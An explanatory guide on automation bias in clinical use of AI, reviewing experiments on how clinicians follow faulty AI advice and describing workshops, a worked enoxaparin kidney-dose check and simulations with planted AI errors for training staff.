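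The larger experiment is less conclusive than its main result suggests, because the protection from seeing an earlier failure may fade as correct advice accumulates. After five correct diagnoses, six of the 22 students with no earlier failure followed the wrong advice, compared with none of the 22 who had seen one. After 20 correct diagnoses, the numbers were three and two. Reichenbach and colleagues found no significant effect of the longer run, but with such small numbers they could easily have missed one.

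That matters because clinical tools can go for weeks without an obvious error. In both experiments, the students experienced the failures and took the test on the same day, so the results don't show how well people check a month later. They do give a hospital a reason to repeat its drills and test staff after a gap.

Seeing an AI fail can also make people trust it too little. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) tested whether debugging an AI system would help users rely on it more appropriately. The results did not show that it would, though the researchers did not rule out a benefit. They warn that showing people an AI's weaknesses can anchor them to a low opinion of it, so that they rely on it too little. They also raise the problem of users who overestimate themselves and underestimate the AI.

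A training session should therefore include plenty of correct advice, some of it surprising. If every odd-looking dose in a drill is wrong, pharmacists can score full marks by rejecting anything unfamiliar, and they would then reject good advice at work.

### Checking without taking in the result

Telling staff to open the chart before they accept advice will not stop every error. In another experiment with the life-support simulation, 18 students followed the aid's first wrong diagnosis (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*). Only 7 of them had skipped part of the check. The other 11 had opened all the information they needed and still accepted the diagnosis.

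The time they spent on each reading helps to explain this. Students who caught the error slowed down when the readings contradicted the aid. Those who missed it spent no longer on each reading than when the aid was right. They still went through the steps of the check, but apparently without thinking about what they saw.

Reichenbach and colleagues looked for the same effect by stopping the simulation right after the wrong diagnosis and asking the students what they had seen. Eleven students had followed the wrong advice, and five of them had opened every reading they needed. Four of those five could not correctly recall what the readings showed. Three remembered the nitrogen flow as normal when it had been much too low. Only one student followed the aid despite knowing that the evidence contradicted it.

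In a drill, a trainer can similarly ask a pharmacist who has just approved a dose what the latest kidney result was. If the pharmacist opened the result but cannot say what it showed, they need practice in comparing the result with the advice, and a reminder to open the chart will not help.

Manzey and colleagues also found that students almost always completed the check for simple faults. They were less thorough with complex faults that required them to try out control actions as well as look at readings, especially when the aid would carry out the repair for them. This fits Sánchez's suggestion that people check AI less well when checking takes more effort. A trainer who uses only easy cases will therefore overestimate how well staff check.

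### Whether training can prevent automation bias

The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, by Parasuraman and Manzey, concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions" and that it affects teams as well as individuals. In 2017, *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* listed exposure to failures, teaching about the bias and prompts to verify among the remedies that had so far had little success.

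The experiments support the review if "prevented" means "eliminated". Some students still missed alarms and followed wrong diagnoses after experiencing the same kinds of failure, and training with missed alarms did not make students less likely to follow wrong diagnoses. But the results contradict any claim that training makes no difference. Experiencing a wrong diagnosis cut the share of students who followed the next one by more than three-quarters, and Skitka and colleagues reduced commission errors by teaching alone. The review is less likely to mean that training makes no difference, because Manzey also worked on the Berlin experiments.

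Training can reduce missed errors and still leave too many. In the hypothetical pharmacy where AI gives wrong advice on 20 orders a day, one error a day would still get through even if training cut the pharmacists' miss rate to 5%. That would be a good result for a few hours of practice, but if the error could kill someone, the hospital would also need another safeguard.

The size of the benefit is also hard to predict. Among students who had never seen the aid misdiagnose before, about 74% followed its wrong diagnosis in the 2008 experiment but only 20.4% did in the 2010 experiment, even though both used versions of the same simulation. Because results varied this much within one laboratory, a hospital has good reason to measure its own staff instead of relying on a percentage from either study.

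### Teaching doctors how AI works

The remaining option is to teach how AI works and how to judge its answers. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors registered to practise in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

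In the trial, which ran from June to August 2025, each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose whether to use recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual resources. The researchers randomly assigned 22 doctors to see the recommendations unchanged and the other 22 to see versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. According to *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the trial's registration, doctors earned points for plausible diagnoses, findings that supported or opposed each one, their final choice and sensible next steps. A doctor could lose points for weak reasoning even when the final diagnosis was right.

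| Outcome | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Accuracy of the top-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

The 95% confidence interval for the adjusted fall in the reasoning score is 8.3 to 19.7 points, so chance is a poor explanation for it. The scores appear to cover all six cases, including the three in which both groups saw unaltered advice. If so, the doctors probably did considerably worse on the three faulty cases than the average suggests. Use of the AI was optional, and about 70% of the participants in each group consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

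The result is still relevant even though GPT-4o is now an old model. The researchers inserted the errors themselves, so the finding is about how doctors respond to a wrong answer and does not depend on how often the model gives one. A newer model would make fewer mistakes, but its mistakes might be harder to spot.

This trial shows that trained doctors are still vulnerable to AI errors, but it cannot show whether the training works. Every doctor in both groups had taken the course, and the trial compared good advice with faulty advice. Measuring how much the course helped would have required a group of doctors who had not taken it. If untrained doctors had lost 28 points because of the same errors, the course might have halved the damage, but if they had lost 14 points, it would have made no difference.

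The Berlin experiments have a similar gap. The researchers warned every student, so the experiments show that experience adds something to a warning, but not what effect the warning had on its own.

The trial also had no group that worked without AI, so it is unclear whether the doctors who saw faulty advice did worse than they would have on their own. They did worse than the doctors who saw good advice, but some of that difference could come from good advice helping the other group.

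Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raised a different objection in a published reply, arguing that wrong information from any source has this effect. If they are right, the trial shows that doctors are vulnerable to misleading information in general, and "automation bias" may be the wrong name for what it measured. The trial cannot settle this because no group received the same errors from a colleague or a textbook. The experiment that Sánchez describes supports the reply, since wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labelled as coming from AI or from a human expert.

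The objection affects what a course should teach more than whether to hold one. If doctors are swayed by plausible wrong information in general, they need practice in testing any suggested diagnosis against the patient's findings, whether it comes from a person or an AI. Lessons about how LLMs work might be the natural remedy if the problem were specific to machines. The course in Pakistan did cover critical evaluation, but neither the trial's abstract nor its registration mentions practice with planted errors.

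### The trial that is still missing

No published trial seems to have randomly assigned clinicians to receive training or not and then measured how many AI errors they caught. Several studies come close. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* enrolled 60 doctors, but all had received AI training. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial of cues about the accuracy of the AI's advice, enrolled 72 doctors, who had also all received AI training.

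Most research on teaching has not tested whether it leads clinicians to catch more errors, and the three studies described here cannot show this. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) piloted, with second-year medical students, a lecture on the limits of AI followed by a diagnostic exercise with a chatbot. In *Which curriculum components do medical students find most helpful*, Waldock, Lam and colleagues (2025) asked students which parts of their education had helped them evaluate AI output. *Beyond the Black Box* measured the confidence and opinions of hospital doctors in training who attended a 30-minute workshop.

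A small, inexpensive trial could be useful. Researchers could give every pharmacist in the study a short warning about a dosing tool and randomly choose half of them to practise on wrong doses as well. A month later, all the pharmacists would review orders that included wrong doses, missing allergy warnings and plenty of correct advice. Their responses to the wrong doses would show whether the practice had worked and lasted, and their responses to the missing warnings would show whether it carried over to a different failure. How often they rejected correct advice would show whether they had become too suspicious.

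Until someone runs such a trial, hospitals have to rely on the Berlin results and allow for the differences between students and clinicians. A warning takes little effort, so it can be given to everyone. An explanation of the tool is worth including where it helps people predict a failure, for example that the software uses the last recorded weight even if it is months old. Most of the training time should go to practice on the failures themselves.

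## Running a workshop on checking an AI recommendation

A trainer can teach the basics of checking AI advice in half an hour. The Mayo Clinic did this with its internal medicine residents, who are qualified doctors training in a specialty. *Beyond the Black Box*, published in November 2026, describes the session in enough detail for other hospitals to copy it. The session replaced one of four journal clubs, in which residents practise judging medical research. The residents did no preparation and used whichever LLM they preferred on their own phones, tablets or laptops. The trainer needed only slides, a projector and an internet connection.

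### The half-hour session

| Minutes | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | The trainer explains why AI answers need checking and reminds residents not to enter patients' details. |
| 2–10 | The trainer covers common errors and biases, and how to write a useful prompt, for example by asking the AI to compare alternatives, list risks and state its uncertainty. |
| 10–20 | Each resident asks an LLM about a fictional patient, then compares the answer with those of one or two colleagues. |
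| 20–28 | The trainer teaches three checks. |
| 28–30 | The trainer asks residents to check more carefully when the clinical risk is higher. |

The whole group also discusses the patient case before learning the checks. The timetable includes no time for this discussion, so a trainer who follows it has to shorten another activity.

The Mayo team deliberately put the case before the checks. Residents saw different tools give different answers to the same question and realised that they could not always tell which was right, which gave them a reason to want a method for checking. This experience was milder than that of students in the Berlin experiments, who found out that their automated aid had failed. A trainer can make the workshop more like the Berlin experiments by telling the group which answers were wrong and why.

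The three checks are:

- **Is the answer stable and consistent?** Residents rephrase the question or run it again, and ask the AI to justify its answer and explain its uncertainty.
- **Do trusted sources confirm it?** They compare the answer with guidelines, published research or a clinical reference, and open any sources the AI cites.
- **Does it fit this patient?** They consider the patient's condition, preferences and values.

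The Mayo team adapted these from the questions residents already ask about a research paper: whether the study is valid, what it found and whether it applies to their patient. Four physicians agreed on the wording and revised it slightly after feedback from the first three sessions. They intended the checklist for teaching and did not validate it as a measure of skill.

### What the survey results mean

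Among residents who answered a survey, the share who felt confident that they could critically appraise AI output rose from 60.4% before the workshop to 79.5% afterwards. The share who worried about inaccurate AI predictions also rose, from 69.8% to 88.6%, while trust in AI clinical tools changed little (60.4% before and 65.9% after). Of the 42 residents who rated the session, 38 gave it at least 4 out of 5.

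These results do not show that the residents became better at catching errors, because nobody gave them a faulty AI answer and counted how many noticed. The residents completed the surveys immediately before and after the session, so the surveys did not measure what they did on the wards a month later.

Even the rise in confidence is uncertain. The surveys were anonymous, so the Mayo team could not match each resident's answers across the two, and 53 residents completed the first survey but only 44 completed the second. If those 44 had all answered the first survey, and the nine who dropped out had all lacked confidence, the confident share would have risen from 32 of 53 (60%) to 32 of 44 (73%) without anyone changing their mind. That would explain nearly two-thirds of the increase.

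Doctors can also be confident and wrong, as were those who trusted the faulty AI-drafted messages. If a workshop raises confidence without improving skill, doctors may feel safe checking less. A trainer could learn more by giving participants one short faulty case at the start and a different one at the end.

### What a longer workshop adds

*Integrating Generative AI Into Clinical Reasoning Education for Medical Students* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-hour workshop at National Taiwan University, which fifth-year medical students attended in groups of 11 to 13. The workshop had six parts of about 25 minutes each, covering technology in clinical decisions, reasoning and its biases, prompting, verification, patient-centred decisions and planning for future use. For verification, students compared ChatGPT's answers with those from UpToDate and DynaMed, two evidence-based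 references for clinicians. They also used role-play to practise talking to patients.

The extra time mainly allows for practice. Mayo residents spent eight minutes learning all three checks, while the students in Taiwan spent about 25 minutes on verification alone. The students also learned about reasoning errors such as settling on a diagnosis too early. That could be useful if Zwaan and colleagues are right that doctors are vulnerable to plausible wrong information from any source.

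There is no better evidence that the longer workshop helps people catch errors. Liu and colleagues matched the before and after answers of 139 students, whose average rating of their ability to evaluate AI rose from 3.45 to 4.23 on a five-point scale. Because the answers were matched, dropouts cannot explain the rise. But the students rated themselves, their instructors ran the assessment, and the study had no comparison group or test of clinical reasoning.

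The cost is easier to compare. Training 60 doctors takes 30 hours of their time in the Mayo format and 180 hours in the longer one. Until someone shows that three hours works better, a hospital would probably do well to hold a shorter workshop and spend the time it saves on drills. The Mayo team suggests 45 to 60 minutes for groups that want more practice, or two separate sessions. An hour could look like this:

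| Minutes | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0–5 | The trainer describes an error made by a tool the group uses and reminds everyone not to enter patients' details. |
| 5–15 | Participants put a fictional case to an approved LLM and compare the answers. |
| 15–20 | The group discusses the differences, and the trainer explains which answers were wrong. |
| 20–35 | The group works through a faulty dose recommendation together. |
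| 35–45 | Pairs decide whether the AI's citations prove its answer. |
| 45–55 | Each participant checks a new case alone, then learns the correct answer. |
| 55–60 | The group agrees how much checking each of its own AI tasks needs. |

If only half an hour is available, the Mayo team advises keeping the patient case, the discussion and the three checks.

The trainer should bring saved AI answers for the dose recommendation and the final case, because a live tool may not make a mistake during the session. The Mayo team noticed that OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians, seemed to become more consistent during the months they ran the workshop, which made its limitations harder to demonstrate. They suggest using cases in which benefits and risks are closely balanced, since AI answers to these vary more. Such cases are good for showing uncertainty, but the answers may contain no clear error,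 so the group also needs a case with a definite right answer.

### A worked check of an enoxaparin dose

An 82-year-old woman has a clot in a deep leg vein. She weighs 50 kg, and her blood creatinine is 1.6 mg/dL. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up when the kidneys work poorly. The AI recommends 50 mg of enoxaparin, an injectable drug that prevents clotting, twice a day.

**Is the answer stable and consistent?** The participants rephrase the question, and in this prepared example the AI gives the same dose. It explains that the usual treatment is 1 mg per kilogram every 12 hours, which is 50 mg for a 50 kg patient. The arithmetic is correct, but the explanation does not mention her kidneys, so the participants next look up whether her kidney function changes the dose.

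**Do trusted sources confirm it?** The official US label, Sanofi-Aventis' *ENOXAPARIN SODIUM injection, for subcutaneous and intravenous use* (2026), gives 1 mg/kg every 12 hours as a standard dose for this kind of clot. A pharmacist who stopped reading there would approve the order. But the label has a separate dose for patients whose creatinine clearance is below 30 mL/min. Creatinine clearance is an estimate of how much blood the kidneys clear of creatinine each minute, and the participants can calculate it with the Cockcroft-Gault formula:

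Creatinine clearance = (140 − age) × weight in kg ÷ (72 × creatinine in mg/dL)

For a woman, they multiply the result by 0.85. The calculation for this patient is:

1. (140 − 82) × 50 = 2,900
2. 72 × 1.6 = 115.2
3. 2,900 ÷ 115.2 = 25.2
4. 25.2 × 0.85 = 21.4 mL/min

Her clearance is about 21 mL/min, so the label's dose is 50 mg (1 mg/kg) once a day. The AI has recommended twice the right daily amount. Patients with clearance this low had on average 65% more exposure to the drug after repeated 40 mg daily doses, so the label gives a lower dose for them. Too much enoxaparin can cause serious bleeding.

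Participants should learn to find the latest label instead of being handed a simpler source. CMS's *Enoxaparin*, a 2015 table from the US agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, is easier to read and has the same dose for this patient, but it carries a warning that it was current only when published. Hospitals outside the United States should use their own country's label.

**Does it fit this patient?** Participants confirm that her weight is recent and that her creatinine is not still rising. If her creatinine is still rising, her true clearance may be lower than 21 mL/min. They also look for active bleeding, other drugs that increase bleeding (such as aspirin), and a previous dangerous reaction to heparin.

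If participants find nothing else that rules out the drug, the pharmacist should hold the order, call the prescriber and recommend 50 mg once a day. The pharmacist and prescriber should also agree how to watch for bleeding. According to the label, an anti-Factor Xa blood test may help in patients with poor kidney function, but two common clotting tests, PT and aPTT, are not adequate for monitoring this drug. Each participant should write down the decision and the reason for it, including the clearance and the label's dose, so the trainer can see who understood the check.

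Some participants may have suspected the dose but kept quiet because the AI's answer sounded certain. *When Clinical AI and Learner Reasoning Conflict* (2026) proposes four steps for discussing disagreements with an AI in teaching: surface, explore, evaluate and decide. A participant could say that they would have given one dose a day, the group could look for the reason the AI recommended two, and everyone could then compare both answers with the label and settle the dose. The evidence for these steps is limited to illustrative scenarios.

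### A trap in the laboratory report

A participant can look up the woman's kidney function and still approve the wrong dose. Laboratories usually report an estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), another measure of how well the kidneys filter blood. With the 2021 version of the standard US equation, hers would be about 32. That is above the label's cut-off of 30, but the figure is scaled to a body surface area of 1.73 square metres, and she is smaller than that.

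The National Kidney Foundation's *Cockcroft-Gault Equation for Estimating Creatinine Clearance* explains how to correct the reported eGFR for dosing. Participants divide it by 1.73 and multiply the result by the patient's body surface area. If this woman is 155 cm tall, her body surface area is about 1.47 square metres and her corrected eGFR is about 27 mL/min, which is below the cut-off.

Experts disagree about which estimate to use. The Foundation wants clinicians to stop using Cockcroft-Gault for dosing because the formula comes from data on 249 white men and predates standardised creatinine tests. The NHS's *Prescribing medicines in renal impairment*, a summary of advice from the UK medicines regulator, recommends the formula for patients aged 75 and older. ClinCalc's *Creatinine Clearance Calculator* notes that dosing for most drugs still relies on the formula. The disagreement does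 not affect this woman, because both methods put her below 30 when used correctly. When the two estimates fall on opposite sides of a cut-off, staff should follow the hospital's policy or ask a specialist pharmacist.

### Why the AI's own confirmation is weak evidence

In the enoxaparin case, the AI gave the same wrong dose twice. Whatever causes a model to fail to account for kidney function the first time is likely to affect its second answer too. Asking again also will not help if the user omits the creatinine both times.

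Getting the same answer twice from an AI is only weak evidence that the answer is right. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an AI answers 1,000 dosing questions and gets 100 wrong. When a pharmacist asks each question again, the AI repeats 95% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. It therefore repeats 855 right answers and 80 wrong ones, so 8.6% of the repeated answers are wrong, compared with 10% of the original answers.

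Suppose the pharmacist instead looks up every answer in a separate reference, which appears to support 95% of the right answers and only 5% of the wrong ones. Of the answers it appears to support, 855 are right and 5 are wrong, an error rate of 0.6%. The reference helps much more because it rarely contains the same errors as the AI's answers.

A changed answer is more useful than a repeated one. In the same example, the AI changes 45 right answers and 20 wrong ones, so nearly a third of the answers it changes were wrong. Participants should therefore investigate when the AI changes an answer, but they should not proceed just because it repeats one.

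Asking a different model is somewhat better, though two models can miss the same error. Heydari and Alavi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, describe a 2025 comparison of eight AI systems on clinical pharmacy problems, in which three-quarters of the systems overlooked contraindications (reasons a patient should not have a drug). They also describe an experiment with educational software in which using an LLM to judge AI output reportedly cut hallucinations by 70%, although the researchers found four kinds of bias in LLM judges. Automated checking can help, and current models make fewer mistakes than those studied, but only five of the review's 21 sources were empirical. A clinician about to approve a dose still needs to look at the label.

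### Checking whether a citation proves the answer

Many clinical AI tools now show their sources, which makes checking faster but can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, using CORA, which searches guidelines and textbooks, then answers a question and cites passages from them.

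In the August 2026 study, 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they chose an answer alone, then saw CORA's answer with the cited passages, judged whether each passage supported it, and kept or changed their own answer. Their average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and switched away from 23 right ones.

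The results depended heavily on whether the physicians thought a citation supported CORA's answer:

| Situation | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Physician was wrong and CORA was right: physician switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician was right and CORA was wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

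Nearly all the physicians kept their own correct answer when no citation seemed to support CORA's wrong one, but 15 of 23 gave it up when a citation did. They had all committed to an answer before seeing CORA's, so writing down an answer first does not fully protect against this error.

This comparison is observational, because physicians were not randomly assigned to see convincing or unconvincing citations. A physician who already found CORA's answer persuasive may have judged its citations more generously. The wrong answers with convincing citations may also have involved harder questions. The counts are also small, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 17% to 53% for the 35% figure and 79% to 100% for the 92% figure. The gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain and the citations may not have caused all of it.

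The rise in accuracy has a similar weakness, because every physician had a second chance to think about each question. No group in the study reconsidered without CORA, and none saw CORA's answers without citations.

Trainers should not tell staff to ignore citations. When most of the physicians rating a question saw support for CORA's answer in its sources, CORA was right 93% of the time, compared with 66% for the other questions. The physicians who saw no support also rejected a lot of good advice. They needed to be able to distinguish a passage on the right topic from one that proves the answer.

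The enoxaparin case works well as practice. The trainer gives each pair the AI's recommendation with a citation to the label's standard dose. The source is real and official, and it covers the right drug and the right condition. The pairs then answer three questions:

1. Does the source exist?
2. Does the passage say what the AI claims?
3. Does it apply to this patient?

The citation passes the first two questions but fails the third. The pairs should try to underline the words that prove the dose is right for a woman with a clearance of 21 mL/min. They will find none. The trainer can then show them the label's separate dose for patients with poor kidney function. Other examples should fail one of the first two questions, since Heydari and Alavi warn that LLMs can invent references or cite real but irrelevant ones.

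Participants also need some examples in which the citation proves the AI's answer. The physicians in the study read passages with sentences on the topic already highlighted, so staff who have to search a long guideline may find the task harder.

### How much checking each task needs

Staff cannot fully check everything. At three minutes per check, a pharmacy with 1,000 orders a day would need 50 hours of pharmacist time daily. The Mayo workshop therefore teaches residents to check according to risk. For lower-risk tasks, such as organising information or drafting patient education, a clinician may only need to review and edit the text. Residents learn to treat a diagnosis or treatment recommendation as a hypothesis and verify it before using it.

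That division is a good start, but the type of task can be a poor guide to its risk. Drafting a message sounds like clerical work, yet the draft that overlooked a child's ketoacidosis could have led to a death. A better test is to ask what would happen if the AI were wrong and nobody noticed. In the last part of the workshop, the group can apply this test to its own tools and make a table like this one:

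| What the AI does | What could happen if it is wrong | Suggested check |
|---|---|---|
| Turns a doctor's notes into a list | The list omits a detail | Compare the list with the notes |
| Writes a leaflet about injecting a drug | A patient follows a wrong instruction | Read every line and confirm each dose and warning |
| Drafts a reply about new symptoms | A patient delays urgent care | Read the patient's message and decide how urgent it is before opening the draft |
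| Suggests a diagnosis or an ordinary dose | A patient gets the wrong treatment | Confirm it with a separate source and compare it with the patient's record |
| Suggests a dose of a high-risk drug, such as enoxaparin or chemotherapy | One or two doses cause serious harm | Do the same, and have a second person work out the dose without seeing the AI's answer |

The second pharmacist should not see the AI's answer because it could influence them too. In the enoxaparin case, they would start with the woman's age, weight, creatinine and diagnosis, calculate her creatinine clearance and look up the dose. If they get 50 mg once a day and the AI recommended 50 mg twice a day, the two pharmacists have to resolve the difference before anyone gives the drug.

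## Designing a simulation with planted AI errors

A simulation can show whether people check AI advice without a trainer prompting them, as one would in a workshop. Participants work through realistic cases with AI advice, and some of that advice contains planted errors. Researchers at Imperial College London built a detailed simulation of this kind for intensive care, and a hospital designing its own faces most of the same decisions.

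### The Imperial College simulation

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) asked 38 intensive-care physicians to treat six patients with sepsis in a mock ward. Each patient was a mannequin that the physician could examine. A monitor showed vital signs, a paper chart gave observations and blood results, and a researcher played the bedside nurse from a script.

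For each patient, the physician chose hourly doses of intravenous fluid and noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure. A large error in either dose can be fatal. The physician also rated their confidence and said whether they wanted a senior colleague's opinion. A screen then showed the AI's recommended doses, and the physician answered the same questions again. Finally, they said whether they would intervene if a machine were about to give the AI's doses automatically.

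The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves instead of using a real AI. Each physician saw four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones. The first was always safe, so that everyone began with some trust in the system. One unsafe recommendation was to greatly increase noradrenaline for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves whose blood pressure was already high.

Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract reports 92% for the unsafe ones because it also counts cases where physicians let the dose through but asked for senior help. A senior colleague would probably have caught the error, but none took part. Physicians also asked for help in 36% of cases after safe advice, so a request did not always mean that they had noticed something wrong. The 83% is a better measure of what they could catch by themselves. About 13 of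 the 76 unsafe recommendations got past them.

The physicians wore eye-tracking glasses, which produced usable data for 19 of them. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) report an average of 962 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) on the AI screen after unsafe advice and 704 after safe advice in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*. Nearly all the extra attention went to the recommendation. The screen also showed four explanations of the AI's reasoning. Physicians did not look at these significantly more when the advice was unsafe, but the sample was too small to rule out a difference.

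The physicians also did not look back at the chart or the monitor more often after unsafe advice. Festor and colleagues interpret this as a sign that they were not trying to find out why the advice might be unsafe. But the physicians had just studied the chart and chosen a dose, so they may have remembered enough to reject an extreme one without looking again. Clinicians who see the AI's dose before looking at the patient would not have that memory to rely on.

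### Choosing the skill and the setting

The designer should first write down what a successful participant does, in terms an observer can see and score. For example, "stops a noradrenaline increase when blood pressure is already high, and tells the nurse why" can be scored, while "uses AI safely" is too vague. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Education* proposes simulations with predefined AI faults in which learners have to detect the fault, question the output and correct it. A drill can score these steps separately, since people can manage one and fail at the next.

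In the Imperial simulation, after one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse made three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind about the recommendation. This made no difference in 36 of 38 cases, but two junior physicians who had stopped an unsafe dose then agreed to let it go ahead. Two people are too few to estimate how often this happens on a ward, but enough to justify scripting a colleague to disagree with the participant in at least one case.

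How realistic a simulation has to be depends on the skill being practised. Practising a disagreement with a nurse requires somebody to play the nurse, but checking an X-ray finding requires much less. Lyell, Lustig and colleagues showed this with 34 medical students in Australia in *Using Clinical Simulation to Evaluate AI-Enabled Decision Support*. Each student read a short description of a patient and gave a first diagnosis, then saw a chest X-ray beside AI findings that the researchers had invented, and gave a final diagnosis. The simulation ran in a web browser with free image-viewing software, and a radiologist confirmed the correct answers.

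### Pairing correct and incorrect advice

Correct advice reveals participants who reject everything, so the 29% of safe doses that the Imperial physicians stopped is as important a result as the 83%. The 29% is harder to interpret because nobody knows the ideal doses in sepsis and the physicians' own first choices varied widely. Some may have had good reasons to stop a "safe" dose.

Comparing correct with incorrect advice is fair only if the cases are equally hard. The simplest solution is to write two versions of every case that differ only in what the AI recommends. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) did this with 15 fictional breast-imaging reports in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*. They made two sets of the reports, with each report's estimate of cancer risk correct in one set and wrong in the other. They randomly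 gave each of 20 trainee radiologists one set, so nobody saw the same case twice. The team generated the cases with ChatGPT, which avoided the need for patient data, and two radiologists reviewed and edited them.

Some cases should have no AI advice. The Australian students diagnosed 60% of cases correctly without advice, 81% with correct advice and 49% with incorrect advice. Incorrect advice therefore lowered their accuracy by 11 percentage points, and correct advice raised it by 21. Without the first figure, only the combined difference of 32 points would be known. The breast-imaging simulation had no cases without advice. Its less experienced trainees recommended the right next step in 77.3% of cases with correct estimates and 45.3% with wrong ones, but we can't tell how much of that gap was harm from the wrong estimates.

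### How obvious the errors should be

Larger errors are easier to catch. In *EduPanel* (2026), a non-medical study of AI ratings of teaching videos, experts caught 29% of planted errors when the AI's rating was off by two points, 41% when it was off by three and 55% when it was off by four. They also objected to 10% of the correct ratings, so some of the 29% may have been ordinary disagreement.

The errors in the Imperial simulation were extreme overdoses or underdoses. Festor and colleagues say that this may have made physicians look better at stopping unsafe advice than they are. A physician who rejects ten times the usual dose might accept one and a half times that dose. But the researchers had a good reason to use extreme doses, because physicians varied so widely that some might have prescribed a moderately high dose anyway.

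A designer can avoid this problem by choosing errors that are hard to notice but easy to prove. The enoxaparin dose in the workshop example looks normal, but the drug's label proves it wrong. Before using a case, the designer should ask two or three specialists to work it out without seeing the AI's answer. If they disagree, the case can still start a useful discussion, but it shouldn't count towards anyone's score.

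Most drills need both obvious and subtle errors. An obvious error shows whether people look at the advice at all, so missing one suggests a different problem from missing a subtle one. How obvious an error is depends on the participants. In the breast-imaging cases, the wrong risk estimates were off by 33 to 80 percentage points. They hardly affected the advanced trainees (90.7% correct with good estimates and 89.3% with wrong ones) but badly misled the beginners.

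### How many errors to plant

A third of the recommendations in the Imperial simulation were unsafe. The share should be far lower in ordinary use, where the same physician behaviour would have very different results. The right-hand column below shows the results if 1% of recommendations are unsafe and physicians still stop 83% of unsafe advice and 29% of safe advice.

| | Imperial simulation | Hypothetical ward |
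|---|---|---|
| All recommendations | 228 | 1,000 |
| Unsafe recommendations | 76 | 10 |
| Unsafe recommendations stopped | 63 | 8 |
| Safe recommendations stopped | 44 | 287 |
| Share of stops that prevented an unsafe dose | 59% | 3% |

A simulation with many planted errors teaches a level of suspicion that is rarely justified in real work. More than half of the doses physicians stopped in the simulation were unsafe, but on the ward, an equally suspicious physician would stop about 35 safe doses for each unsafe one. Every stop takes time and may delay treatment. After weeks of finding nothing wrong, most people would probably give up the habit, just as they learn to close pointless alerts.

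Planting errors at the AI's real error rate does not work either. If 1% of the advice is wrong and a drill has 20 cases, 82% of participants will not see a single error. Participants would need 200 cases each to see two errors on average, which would take 18 hours at the 5.4 minutes per case that Nagendran and colleagues recorded.

Rare errors are also easier to miss. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of research on airport baggage checks, compares searches in which 2% of images contain a target with searches in which 50% do. When targets are rare, people find a smaller share of them and raise fewer false alarms, because they become more reluctant to report a target. Staff who catch most errors in a drill will probably catch a smaller share at work, where errors are rarer.

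Planting an AI error in between one in ten and one in four cases seems reasonable for training. In the Berlin experiments, two missed alarms in ten practice faults were enough to make students more watchful. A 15-case drill could have three errors, with the first case always correct. The number should vary between sessions, or participants will relax once they have found the third error. No experiment has established the best proportion for clinicians, so a hospital that starts in this range should track how often people reject correct advice and plant fewer errors if those rejections increase.

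A drill that measures performance can include more errors than one that teaches, because scores based on a few cases per person are very imprecise. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* describes tests of AI models and human readers on reports with 127 planted errors. The researchers found errors in 14.6% of real reports but planted them more densely in the test, so that they could compare the readers using fewer reports. They warn that the results show performance under a stress test, and a hospital should describe its own drill scores in the same way.

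### What to tell participants

The Imperial team told the physicians that the AI had done well on past patient data but that nobody had yet tested it on new patients. This was a plausible description of a new hospital tool, and it gave them a reason to be careful without saying that some advice would be unsafe. Lyell and colleagues told the students more directly that the AI had sometimes been wrong and that they should always double-check it, but the students still did worse with incorrect advice than with none.

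A warning may help more people notice errors. In an experiment described in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who had heard about AI errors later said they had noticed some, compared with 81.6% of those who had not heard about them. But these figures are self-reported, and people who expect errors may be more likely to say they saw one.

For most hospital drills, the fairest approach is to tell staff that some of the advice may be wrong, but not how much or in which cases. This warning will probably make them perform better in the drill than they do in everyday work. Giving no warning makes the test more realistic, but staff who feel tricked may distrust the next drill and the people who run it. A hospital should withhold the warning only if it needs the more realistic measurement and an ethics or staff committee has agreed beforehand.

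Participants should learn before they leave that the AI errors were planted. At Imperial, the researchers explained afterwards that the recommendations were invented, so that the exercise would not prejudice physicians against real AI tools. This matters even more when a drill imitates software the hospital uses, because a nurse who believes the real sepsis score made those mistakes may ignore it on the next shift.

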